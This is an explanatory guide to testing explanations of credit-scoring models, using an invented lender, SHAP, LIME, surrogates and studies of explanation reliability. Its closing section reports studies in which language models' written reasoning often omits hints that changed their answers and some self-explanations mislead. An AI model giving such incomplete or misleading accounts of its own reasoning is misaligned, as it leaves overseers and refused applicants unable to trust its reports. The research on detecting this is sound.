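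2. It extends the branch where the most improvement is possible. To find it, it multiplies the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those that the tree still gets wrong.
3. If few real cases reach that branch, it makes up more and asks the network about them. In the published experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases for each new question in the tree.
4. It stops when almost all the cases in each branch get the same answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit. The limit in the experiments was 15 questions.

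Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of test cases in which the tree and the network gave the same answer. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a genetics task to 95.9% on predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. On heart disease, the tree was right in 81.8% of cases, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for an ordinary decision tree trained directly on the data. TREPAN generates its extra cases by drawing each feature separately, so when features are correlated, some of the cases it runs through the network describe people who couldn't exist.

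The invented lender can fit an additive surrogate to its eight rows, giving each row equal weight. The best fit is

estimate = 0.5 + 10 × D + 12 × M + 3 × S

where each letter is 1 if the applicant has the feature and 0 otherwise.

| High debt (D) | Missed payment (M) | Short history (S) | Model | Surrogate | Decision by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 4% | 0.5% | approve |
| yes | no | no | 8% | 10.5% | approve |
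| no | yes | no | 10% | 12.5% | approve |
| no | no | yes | 6% | 3.5% | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 24% | 22.5% | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 10% | 13.5% | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 12% | 15.5% | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 30% | 25.5% | refuse |

For estimates instead of decisions, the usual measure of fit is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between surrogate and model) / (sum of squared gaps between the model's estimates and their average)

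Here it is 1 − 78/584, or 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fidelity is 100%, because the surrogate makes the same decision as the model in all eight cases.

The surrogate agrees with the model on every decision, but this doesn't show that their reasons match, so a supervisor who saw these two figures might wrongly accept the surrogate as a description of the model. The surrogate always adds 12 points for a missed payment, while the model adds 6 for an applicant with no other feature and 16 for one with high debt. The lender could also use a short decision tree that checks debt and then missed payments. It would agree with every decision too, but wouldn't mention account history.

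The difference would matter if the lender began refusing everyone at 12% or more. The surrogate would then wrongly refuse two of the eight kinds of applicant, those with only a missed payment and those with high debt and a short history.

Fidelity is also misleadingly high when refusals are rare. The scorecard in the first section approves everybody. If only 5% of applicants had both high debt and a missed payment, the scorecard would agree with 95% of the model's decisions, which is higher than TREPAN's fidelity on three of its four tasks. A firm should therefore report fidelity separately for refused applicants, where the scorecard's would be zero.

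### Looking for interactions

The individual curves aren't parallel, which shows that debt and missed payments interact. The lender can confirm this with the surrogate. Adding a term for applicants with both features raises R² from 0.87 to 0.99, while adding a term for either of the other two pairs leaves it at 0.87. A firm whose model has 30 features can test all 435 pairs this way and plot only the few that clearly improve the fit.

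SHAP has its own version, called interaction values, which splits each attribution into the feature's own effect and its shared effects with every other feature. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. The researchers estimated that, without a shortcut for trees, a kidney disease dataset with 10,745 records would need almost two days of computing time for ordinary attributions and more than three years for interaction values.

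### Looking for proxies

Removing a forbidden feature from a model doesn't remove the information if other features contain it. A firm can test this by training a second model to predict the forbidden feature from the credit model's inputs. An AUC near 0.5 means the inputs contain almost no trace of it. If the AUC is much higher, the firm can rank the second model's inputs by importance and check which are also important in the credit model. The invented lender would find time at the address near the top of both lists. A lender that doesn't record the forbidden feature, in this case place of birth, would first need a sample of customers willing to disclose it.

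In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) ran this test on public records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, about a quarter of whom had defaulted. They trained 12 models by combining two algorithms (logistic regression and XGBoost), three ways of correcting for the small number of defaults, and data with or without personal characteristics. All 12 did well on three standard fairness measures.

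In the models that had only financial data, a customer's payment record mattered most, as one would expect. Unexpectedly, marital status, age and education each had a higher averaged SHAP value than any financial feature in the models that also had personal characteristics. Marital status was usually first, with a normalised value of up to 0.195. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status, so an American bank that found this would have a legal problem.

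The finding may partly reflect how the data are arranged. The financial information is spread over many monthly columns for bills, payments and late payments, so its importance is divided among them, while marital status has only one column. The payment columns might well rank first if their importance were added together. The models were also only slightly more accurate than simply predicting that everybody would repay, at 76% to 78% against about 75%. A bank should check both points before it concludes that its model relies on marital status.

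Navya and colleagues could predict customers' sex from the other features with an AUC of up to 0.65, and did better when the inputs included age and marital status. This means that the inputs contain some information about sex. They treat it as proof of hidden bias, but it does not show that women got worse decisions, and the fairness measures showed hardly any difference. Among the purely financial features, the credit limit and the latest bill were the most predictive of sex. The credit limit also reflects the bank's earlier judgment of the customer, so a model that relies on it partly repeats old decisions, including any unfair ones.

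### When the key factors change

A model's calculation stays the same after training, but the applicants change, so many firms rank the factors again at intervals and compare the lists. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether this works by adding random errors to several datasets without retraining the models.

Distorting age and race in the COMPAS data raised the share of non-reoffenders whom the model wrongly rated as high risk from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the privileged group. Overall accuracy fell only slightly. The ranking by averaged SHAP values did not reveal the change, since age wasn't among the top five features before or after. In a decision tree fitted as a surrogate, by contrast, age was among the five main features before the change and dropped out afterwards.

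The results on 1,000 German loans were similar. Mild errors lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.720 to 0.711 but left the top five features by averaged SHAP value in the same order. In the surrogate tree, one of the top five features dropped out and the other four changed rank. Stronger errors lowered the AUC to 0.679 and also changed the SHAP ranking.

Surrogate trees may be too sensitive to serve as an alarm on their own. On household spending data, mild errors left a forest's AUC at 0.870, but only two of the tree's top five features stayed the same. Zafar and colleagues combined the rankings with two statistical checks, and together these raised an alarm in all 22 of their experiments. Every experiment involved a change in the data, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that staff could start to ignore the alarms if there are too many.

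Some changes don't affect any of the rankings. When the new employer came to the town with the closed factory, the applicants' details and the model stayed the same, and only the chance of repayment changed. Lundberg and colleagues dealt with this kind of problem by applying Shapley values to the model's errors instead of its predictions, to find which features make the predictions worse. They tested the method on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, using 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained the model on one year of data and tracked it for three more.

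To test the method, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not visible in the total error, but the plot for one of the rooms showed exactly when it happened. The method also found two previously unknown problems. One was a temporary fault in the hospital's records that affected some procedures under general anaesthesia. The other was that data on a heart condition had improved the forecasts at first but later made them worse, because the technology and staffing for treating it had changed.

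A hospital knows within hours how long a procedure took, but a loan can take a year or more to default. In the meantime, the lender can count the reasons in its refusal letters every month. After the takeover of the other bank, the number of letters giving a short account history as the reason would jump within weeks, long before any loan defaulted.

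## Checking that an explanation is true and useful

Counting the reasons in refusal letters only helps if those reasons are true, because a faulty explanation method makes the counts reflect its own errors instead of the model's behaviour. A firm can test the method by changing the named factors, repeating the explanation, explaining near-identical applicants, comparing it with other methods, and trying it on a model the firm already understands. Most of these tests require only permission to run the model.

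### Changing the named factors

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the factors it names and run the model again. The explanation fails if the result doesn't change as stated, or if changing a supposedly unimportant factor reverses the decision.

When the invented lender compared its refused applicant with somebody who had also missed a payment, SHAP gave the missed payment zero points. That doesn't mean the missed payment didn't matter, as one more run of the model shows. Clearing the missed payment alone lowers the estimate from 30% to 10%, and the lender approves the loan. The zero was correct for that comparison, but it doesn't explain the refusal.

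*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores this test from −1 to 1. Software changes the features, records how much the prediction moves, and checks whether the features with large attributions moved it most. For the lender, the score can be the correlation between the attributions and the actual falls in the prediction.

| | High debt | Missed payment | Short history | Score |
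|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall when the lender clears the feature | 18 | 20 | 6 | – |
| Attributions compared with someone who has none of the features | 10.3 | 12.3 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Attributions compared with someone who has only a missed payment | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0.15 |

A score of 1.00 shows only that the proportions are about right. Even with that score, the missed payment's attribution is 12.3, while clearing the payment lowers the estimate by 20 points.

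Another common check is whether the attributions add up to the gap between the two estimates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to add up, such as SHAP, pass it trivially. Even the explanation with the zero adds up to exactly 20 points, so a supervisor should give this check no weight.

When a letter names two reasons, the lender can remove both from the model's input and see how far the estimate falls, or keep only those two and see whether it stays high. Researchers call these tests comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

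| Reasons named | Estimate without them | Estimate with only them |
|---|---|---|
| High debt and missed payment | 6% | 24% |
| Missed payment and short history | 8% | 12% |
| High debt and short history | 10% | 10% |

Clearing any of the three pairs leads to approval, so comprehensiveness barely distinguishes the right letter from the wrong ones. Sufficiency does distinguish them, because only the pair of high debt and a missed payment is enough on its own for a refusal.

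Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analysed eight published tests and showed that some of them rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace this to a lack of precision about what each explanation is meant to show about the model. For the lender, the falls of 18, 20 and 6 points correctly predict the effect of changing each factor alone, but their total is too large. The Shapley values add up to the correct total but understate the effect of each change. A firm therefore has to decide what its explanation is meant to show before it can test it. In a refusal letter, it makes sense to explain what would have changed the decision.

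Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study a procedure proposed by researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors, divides the score difference between the applicant and an approved reference customer among those factors, and reports the ones with the largest shares. If the reference customer had a missed payment, a two-reason letter to the refused applicant would name debt and the short history, but leave out one of the two changes that would have led to approval.

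Testing the finished letter takes little computing. If it names four reasons, the lender needs only 15 runs of the model, one for each way of clearing them singly or together, while SHAP might use 200,000 runs to find them. The lender should clear related entries together, such as total debt and card balances, because otherwise it will be testing an applicant who couldn't exist.

### Why attributions can't replace that test

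Even with SHAP values, a supervisor may need to run the model again to see how it responds to a change in its inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attribution often can't show this.

Suppose two models use only debt to estimate the risk of default. Both estimate 20% for an applicant who owes €20,000, and both have an average estimate of 13%, so the attribution to debt is 7 percentage points in each. In one model, risk rises steadily with debt. In the other, it peaks at €15,000 and then falls until €25,000, perhaps because the algorithm fitted a chance pattern in a few borrowers who repaid. Paying off €5,000 would lower the applicant's estimate in the first model and raise it in the second, even though the attribution is the same.

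The theorem covers every method whose attributions add up to this kind of gap and which treats features separately when the model does. SHAP is one, and so is Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. Suppose a reader sees only the attribution and has to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the applicant. For sufficiently flexible models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

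where sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when the right answer is yes, and specificity the chance of answering no when it is no, each for the least favourable model. Somebody who tosses a coin gets 50% on both, which is already the limit.

The proof concerns worst cases, and it doesn't apply to linear models or to the lender's three yes-or-no features. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks, training ten on each of five tabular datasets (including credit approvals) and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range to measure how the model responded. They then checked whether the attributions showed which direction would raise the output and which features the model was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods that measure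 the model's slope at the test case did much better on some of the tables, but not on images.

Their remedy is to run the model many times. If the output never changes by more than the input does, n random trials will detect sensitivity to one feature with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

where δ is the size of the change in the feature and ε the smallest effect worth detecting. For a 5% change and a 1% effect, five trials give 92%. Checking ten features in combination takes about 20,000 runs for a similar result.

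Later work has mostly extended these findings. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person whose x₂ is 4. If other people's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the attribution of x₂ is −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it is +12. In both cases, a small increase in x₂ lowers the score at the same rate, so this person can't use the attribution's sign to decide whether to raise or lower x₂.

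Correlated features can also make the ranking of factors unreliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated features have equal effects, any model that ranks one higher has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks them in the opposite order. In its simulations, the order flipped about half the time. The problem disappears when the two effects differ enough.

One fix is to give a whole group of features a single attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary additive attributions fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can succeed. This also supports reporting all the debt measures in a credit model as one reason, though it is still necessary to test whether less debt would have helped.

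### Repeating the explanation

SHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, so a firm should run them several times on the same applicant and model. A method fails this test if the main reasons it gives change between runs.

The top reason given for a refusal can depend on which past customers the software draws to fill in absent features. Suppose the lender uses only two. If one has none of the features and the other has only a missed payment, the refused applicant's debt gets 13.2 points and the missed payment 6.2. If the second customer has only high debt instead, debt gets 5.2 points and the missed payment 15.2.

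Larger samples reduce this effect but don't always remove it. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of model on four datasets, running SHAP five times for each person with 100 background cases, a common setting. The worst result they highlight came from a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public set of loan records. The leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for the same applicant. Choosing the background cases more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. On the smaller set of German loans, the usual leading feature kept its place in about 96% to 97% of runs.

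These changes are easy to miss because the attributions moved only a little. They also affected confident predictions. In one example, a model confidently classed an applicant as a bad risk. In one run, the main reasons were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while in another they were savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

Stable results can also be misleading. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background cases with a small number of typical ones. The explanations then varied much less between runs, but on Give Me Some Credit their top three features often differed from those in a run that used all the training records. Fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, also makes results stable, but the firm gets the same letter every time and never finds out that another seed would have produced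 a different one.

LIME has a similar weakness. *S-LIME* (2021) used LIME to explain one prediction of a medical model 100 times, asking for the five main features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. The paper proposes a stabilised version and notes that it is hard to know in advance how many artificial cases ordinary LIME needs.

A firm can repeat the calculation for a sample of decisions instead of all of them. In the experiment on Give Me Some Credit, one configuration took about 24 hours for 9,000 people on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds each. At that speed, ten repeats for each of 200 refusals would take under six hours. If two factors swap ranks between runs, the letter can name both without ranking them. If a factor appears in only half the runs, the lender should use larger samples in the calculation or find the reasons by changing the inputs directly.

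### Explaining near-identical applicants

Two people with almost the same details and the same estimate should get almost the same reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this into a measurement. For each case x, they searched nearby cases x′ for the largest value of

(difference between the two explanations) / (difference between x and x′)

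One test of stability measures how much an explanation can change when the case changes slightly, and a high value means that a tiny change can produce a very different explanation. The test covered LIME and SHAP on several standard datasets, with random forests as the models, and other methods on images. Explanations of a simple linear model were stable, but those of more complex models often weren't. In one image test, a change to a photograph of a dog that people could hardly see moved the model's confidence in the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the explanation highlighted noticeably different parts of the picture. Methods that vary the inputs, as LIME and SHAP do, were generally less stable than those that use the model's slope.

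The ratio has no universal pass mark, so it is most useful for comparing methods on the same model. A firm also has to check whether the model's own estimate changes sharply between similar applicants. If high debt begins at €20,000, an applicant with all three features who owes €20,001 gets an estimate of 30%, and one who owes €19,999 gets 12%, so their explanations should differ. The explanations would fail if two applicants owing €31,000 and €31,100 both got 30% but their letters gave different reasons.

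Requiring attribution methods to produce results that change only gradually would also be a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite other researchers' proof that such methods can lead to bad advice for people near the approval line, where the right advice may change abruptly.

### Comparing methods

A firm can also explain the same refusal with two or more methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such tools. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features came out on top, in what order and in which direction, but hardly at all about the exact numbers. The team therefore measured agreement with simple fractions, such as

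feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

For the refused applicant, LIME ranks the missed payment first and debt second. SHAP gives the same ranking when its reference is someone with none of the features, so the agreement at k = 2 is 1. When the reference is the customer with only a missed payment, SHAP ranks debt first and the short history second. The agreement then falls to ½ because the two lists share only debt, which has a different rank in each.

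Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On data about 4,937 criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced rankings that ran in opposite directions. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, which has 20 features instead of seven, and at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression. However, two methods agreed closely in one of the image tests.

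The team also reported that 86% of the practitioners in an online survey had no principled way of settling disagreements between explanations, but that figure covers only the 14 people who said they met such disagreements at work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer and two used a measure such as faithfulness. More worrying, when participants chose between conflicting explanations in the survey itself, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better. An explanation showing that a model relies on a person's town would not match most people's intuition, so people who choose this way would tend to discard the explanation that reveals the fault.

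*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark that includes artificial data and real credit data, found that no attribution method was best in all conditions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models so that explanation methods would agree about them. This may make a firm's reports more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, for instance because both tested the model on applicants who could not exist.

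Explanation methods sometimes disagree only because they are used to answer different questions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) used real credit records to compare declined applicants with people who had passed. When the comparison group's late-payment records were more like those of the declined applicants, heavy use of credit lines became the largest factor. When methods disagree, the firm should therefore check whether they used the same reference group, then test the competing reasons on the model.

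### Trying the method on a known model

The lender can check any explanation method against its eight-row table, because it knows the right answers. The version of SHAP that gave points to the payment reminder fails this test, because the model ignores the reminder.

A bank whose model uses 30 features can build a similar test. It keeps its real applicants' records, so that the correlations between features are realistic, but replaces the outcomes with ones generated by a rule it has written. For example, the rule might make people default only if they have both high debt and a missed payment. The bank then trains a model on these outcomes, checks that the model has learned the rule, and runs the explanation method. The method fails if it leaves out a factor in the rule or reports one that the model ignores. A rule without interactions would make the test too easy, since even weak methods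 can explain a model that only adds up the effects of its features.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues trained one model on real diagnoses of breast tumours and another on randomly assigned diagnoses. The first was right in 96% of cases and the second in 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. Both sets of explanations may describe their own model correctly, since a model trained on random diagnoses still uses its inputs in some way. But a reader can't conclude from a sensible-looking explanation that the model has learned anything.

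### When the firm and the reader have opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues accept post hoc explanation methods where everyone wants the same thing, such as when developers look for faults in their own model. They argue that these methods fail in adversarial contexts, where the firm giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests.

They start from the premise that explanations are legally meant to help people contest decisions, do better next time or judge whether a system deserves trust. A false explanation serves none of these purposes. This seems right, although an explanation needn't be complete to be useful. An applicant who learns only that a missed payment was decisive can still dispute it if the record is wrong.

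They then argue that a bank expecting a challenge has no incentive to reveal how its system works, and would rather give reasons that nobody can contest. The bank's interests conflict only partly with the applicant's, because the bank also loses a good customer when it refuses someone over another person's missed payment, and giving false reasons can break the law. But the bank's incentives to be truthful are weakest when the true reason is discrimination, which is when an explanation matters most. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be designed to mislead.

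The central premise is that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so several explanations are equally defensible. Four methods gave visibly different explanations for one prediction about a person's income. The team found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in the German loan data. They also trained two models that agreed on 94% of predictions in a medical dataset but could still have quite different SHAP explanations for a patient who got the same prediction from both.

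The replies to this premise are stronger. Two models may rely on different factors, but that doesn't make the explanation ambiguous, because only one of them was used to refuse the applicant. The 100 counterfactuals can all be true, just as the applicant could have got the loan with lower debt or with a clean payment record. The analysis by Shanklin and colleagues suggests that much of the disagreement disappears once someone specifies what is being claimed. "We would have approved you without the missed payment" is either true or false, while the weaker statement that debt contributed 40% depends on a reference group that the bank chose. However, Shanklin and colleagues also find that the American rules on refusal letters leave some of these choices to the bank.

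Bordt and colleagues conclude that, because a decision has no single true reason, outsiders can't show that the bank picked the wrong explanation. An examiner can only check whether the explanation is consistent with the model. A supervisor can reduce this problem by making the bank fix its method, reference group and sample size in advance. The examiner can then recalculate a few explanations and see whether they match. This works less well if the bank fixes choices that suit it, so the supervisor should ask for the reasons behind them.

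Checking an explanation requires running the model, and an examiner who can run it would do better to test directly for problems such as discrimination, using data they choose. Explanations are still useful, though. The examiner has to decide which of a billion combinations of inputs to try, and a list of key factors with time at the address near the top is a useful hint. A refused applicant can't run the model and has only the letter.

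The argument therefore holds when a supervisor relies on attributions that the firm calculated and selected itself. It is much weaker against specific statements about what would have changed a decision, if someone independent can run the model. Bordt and colleagues suggest using readable models where society is unwilling to give a firm any discretion, but add that nobody seems to have studied how well such models work with an uncooperative firm.

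### Whether explanations help people judge a model

An explanation may accurately describe how a model reached a decision and still not help a loan officer decide when to overrule the model. Researchers test whether explanations help by asking people to predict what a model will do with new cases, or by giving people the model's advice and counting how often they follow it when it is wrong.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment close to lending, in which non-experts were given a table of personal data and advice from a random forest. Some participants also saw which features had counted most, and others saw similar examples. Only the examples improved performance overall, and people who saw the important features did worse than the control group. In a second experiment, which used text, only examples helped. Loan officers might therefore benefit from seeing a few similar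 past borrowers and how their loans turned out, as well as the key factors.

People may also pay less attention to an AI system's explanations when the system is wrong, which is when they need them most. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people judged whether to agree with an AI system's verdicts on claims. Participants said they used its explanations 55.5% of the time when the system was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. They found it more helpful to have explanations than not, and one described spotting errors in the system's logic by reading them, but how helpful people find an explanation doesn't show how many errors they catch.

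Explanations can also make people trust a model more. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews a 2021 experiment with over 1,500 participants, who were more likely to accept a model's recommendations, including wrong ones, when each came with an explanation. People working with the model still did better than the model alone.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 loan decisions right. Without explanations, an officer corrects four of the ten errors and wrongly overrules five good decisions, so 89 of the final decisions are right. With explanations, the officer trusts the model more, corrects only two errors and wrongly overrules one good decision, so 91 are right. The overall result is better, but the officer catches half as many of the model's errors. If the bank presents human review as its safeguard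 against those errors, the number caught matters more than the number of correct final decisions.

How much explanations help depends heavily on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies by comparing people's accuracy with and without explanations. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but their value was quite different when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The paper recommends testing how people do without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. For example, an officer who already checks payment records learns little from an explanation that cites a missed payment, but might not have noticed that the model relies on the applicant's town.

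*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made people do worse, both with the AI and when they later worked alone. In many such experiments, people can see mistakes for themselves, but a loan officer can't see whether a predicted default risk is wrong. According to the paper, these studies measured how accurate people were, not whether they understood the model.

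Readable models don't guarantee better oversight. Krishna and colleagues cite one study in which models meant to be readable made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes, and another in which data scientists misunderstood the explanation tools they used to find faults.

A bank can measure the effect of explanations on its own staff. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes a design for this, tested with 42 people. The researchers trained a model of bicycle rentals on limited data, so that it made systematic errors that an attentive person could correct, and compared different kinds of help. The invented lender could run a similar test with its old model, which refuses everybody from the town whose factory closed. It would give its officers 100 applications, 20 of them from that town, and tell them about the new employer. Half the officers would see only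 the model's estimates, and the other half would also see the key factors. About 19 of the 20 refusals from the town would be wrong. If the officers who see "town" as the main reason don't overturn more of these refusals than the other officers do, the bank can't count their review as a safeguard.

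## Explaining decisions made with large language models

The explanation methods described so far start from a list of features, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, doesn't need one. A lender can give the model an applicant's bank statements, payslips and covering letter, ask whether to approve the loan, and get back a recommendation with reasons.

Suppose the invented lender uses a large language model to assess the refused applicant's file. The file shows the high debt, the missed payment and the short account history. It also contains the employer's address, a spelling mistake in the covering letter and a clerk's note that the applicant seemed nervous. Any of these could have affected the recommendation, and so could the order of the pages. Nobody can list every feature of a text, and SHAP has no obvious average to substitute for a missing sentence.

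A language model can also give different recommendations for the same file, because it picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain. The lender probably didn't train the model itself, because few financial firms have the money or computing power to do so, and suppliers may refuse to explain how they trained it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Taken literally, that would rule out most language models. American guidance from 2011 is less strict and lets banks rely more on changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes.

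In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues described financial firms as cautious about using AI for critical business, especially where it deals with customers. By November 2026, according to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework for examiners treated credit decisions as a normal use of generative systems, although the American guidance on model risk excludes them. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors had published its own examination framework for AI in September. Neither authority can draw on an agreed method for explaining a language model's decision. A lender can look at the reasons the model writes, test how it responds to changed documents, or try to trace what happens inside it.

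### The model's own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. A supervisor can't rely on this text alone, because it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured how often this happens. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results and repeats the experiment on other models. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The six kinds of hint include an expert's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer and an answer key that someone had obtained without permission.

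When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an explanation's length and apparent care do not show that it is complete.

Young ran 12 openly available models on 498 questions and found 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young thinks the increase probably came from more explicit hints, a possible change in the model, and the judge's broader definition of a mention. With a different automated judge, the overall figure was 82.6%, so none of these percentages can serve as the error rate for loan files.

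The differences between hints are more useful to a lender. Models mentioned their supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%), followed by the expert's opinion (53.9%), and mentioned the stolen answer key most often (79.4%). Loan files often contain hints of the first two kinds, such as the record of an earlier refusal or a branch manager's opinion of the customer.

Young also counted keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer that a user sees. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The count is rough, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. A lender that saves only the final answer may therefore lose the text that more often mentions what influenced the decision.

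A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision on a similar case. They turned records about patients, employees and bank customers into short descriptions, and 18 models made a yes-or-no judgment on each. Five other models then guessed what the first would decide after a change of one or two details, with and without its explanation. The score is

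gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers guess right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a stronger model that had reached the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

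But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. For leading models the share was about 7%, and larger commercial models weren't clearly better than smaller ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it intervened. Misleading explanations weren't mostly about characteristics like sex, though. In predicting income, they were more common when education or occupation changed, but no more common when sex or race did.

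Language models are worse at stating what would have changed their decision, which is what a refused applicant most needs to know. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to change a case so that their own prediction would flip, then presented the changed case afresh to test whether it did. When the models could make any change they liked, their income predictions flipped 97% of the time, but the changes were far too large. For example, OpenAI's o3 often chose the maximum for every feature when asked to turn a cheap house into an expensive one. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models succeeded on income only 36% of the time.

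If a lender's model writes that an applicant would have got the loan with €4,000 less debt, the lender should test that claim before putting it in a letter.

### Changing a fact and running the file again

As with any other model, the lender can test a reason by changing the fact behind it and seeing whether the decision changes. With text, the lender also has to check whether the decision changed because of that fact or would have changed after any edit.

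Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows how to test whether the reason a model gives for a decision affects that decision. Small open models chose between candidates, mostly films, described in short profiles, and said what a rejected candidate's profile lacked, such as a director's date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again, using an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control.

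In one group of 387 cases, when only one of the two added sentences changed the model's choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. Two other groups showed no clear difference. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the rejected candidate's profile than to a profile the model hadn't mentioned. Without a control, a lender could easily mistake this sort of effect for proof that a fact mattered.

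Suppose the hypothetical lender runs the refused applicant's original file through the model 100 times. It then edits one fact at a time and runs each version 100 times. As a control, it changes the name of the employer's street, which shouldn't affect the decision.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs | Fall in refusals | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83 | – | – |
| Payment made on time | 31 | 52 | ±12 |
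| Debt below €20,000 | 38 | 45 | ±12 |
| Longer account history | 79 | 4 | ±11 |
| Different street name | 85 | −2 | ±10 |

The margin of error for the difference between two versions is

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that end in refusal and n is the number of runs of each version. For the missed payment, this is 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100), or about 0.12. The true fall is therefore probably between 40 and 64 points.

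The missed payment and the debt clearly matter. The account history might matter a little or not at all, and 100 runs are too few to tell which. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 2 points would take about 3,000 runs of each version. The lender doesn't need to know this for a refusal letter, because a factor that moves the refusal rate by 4 points isn't a principal reason.

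In the first row, the same applicant with the same documents would get the loan in 17 of 100 runs, so part of the truthful answer to "why was I refused?" is bad luck. The lender could run each file five times and follow the majority. This applicant would then be refused about 96% of the time, compared with about 18% if the payment record were clean. Decisions would be more consistent, and the explanation "we would have approved you without the missed payment" would be true more often, but not always.

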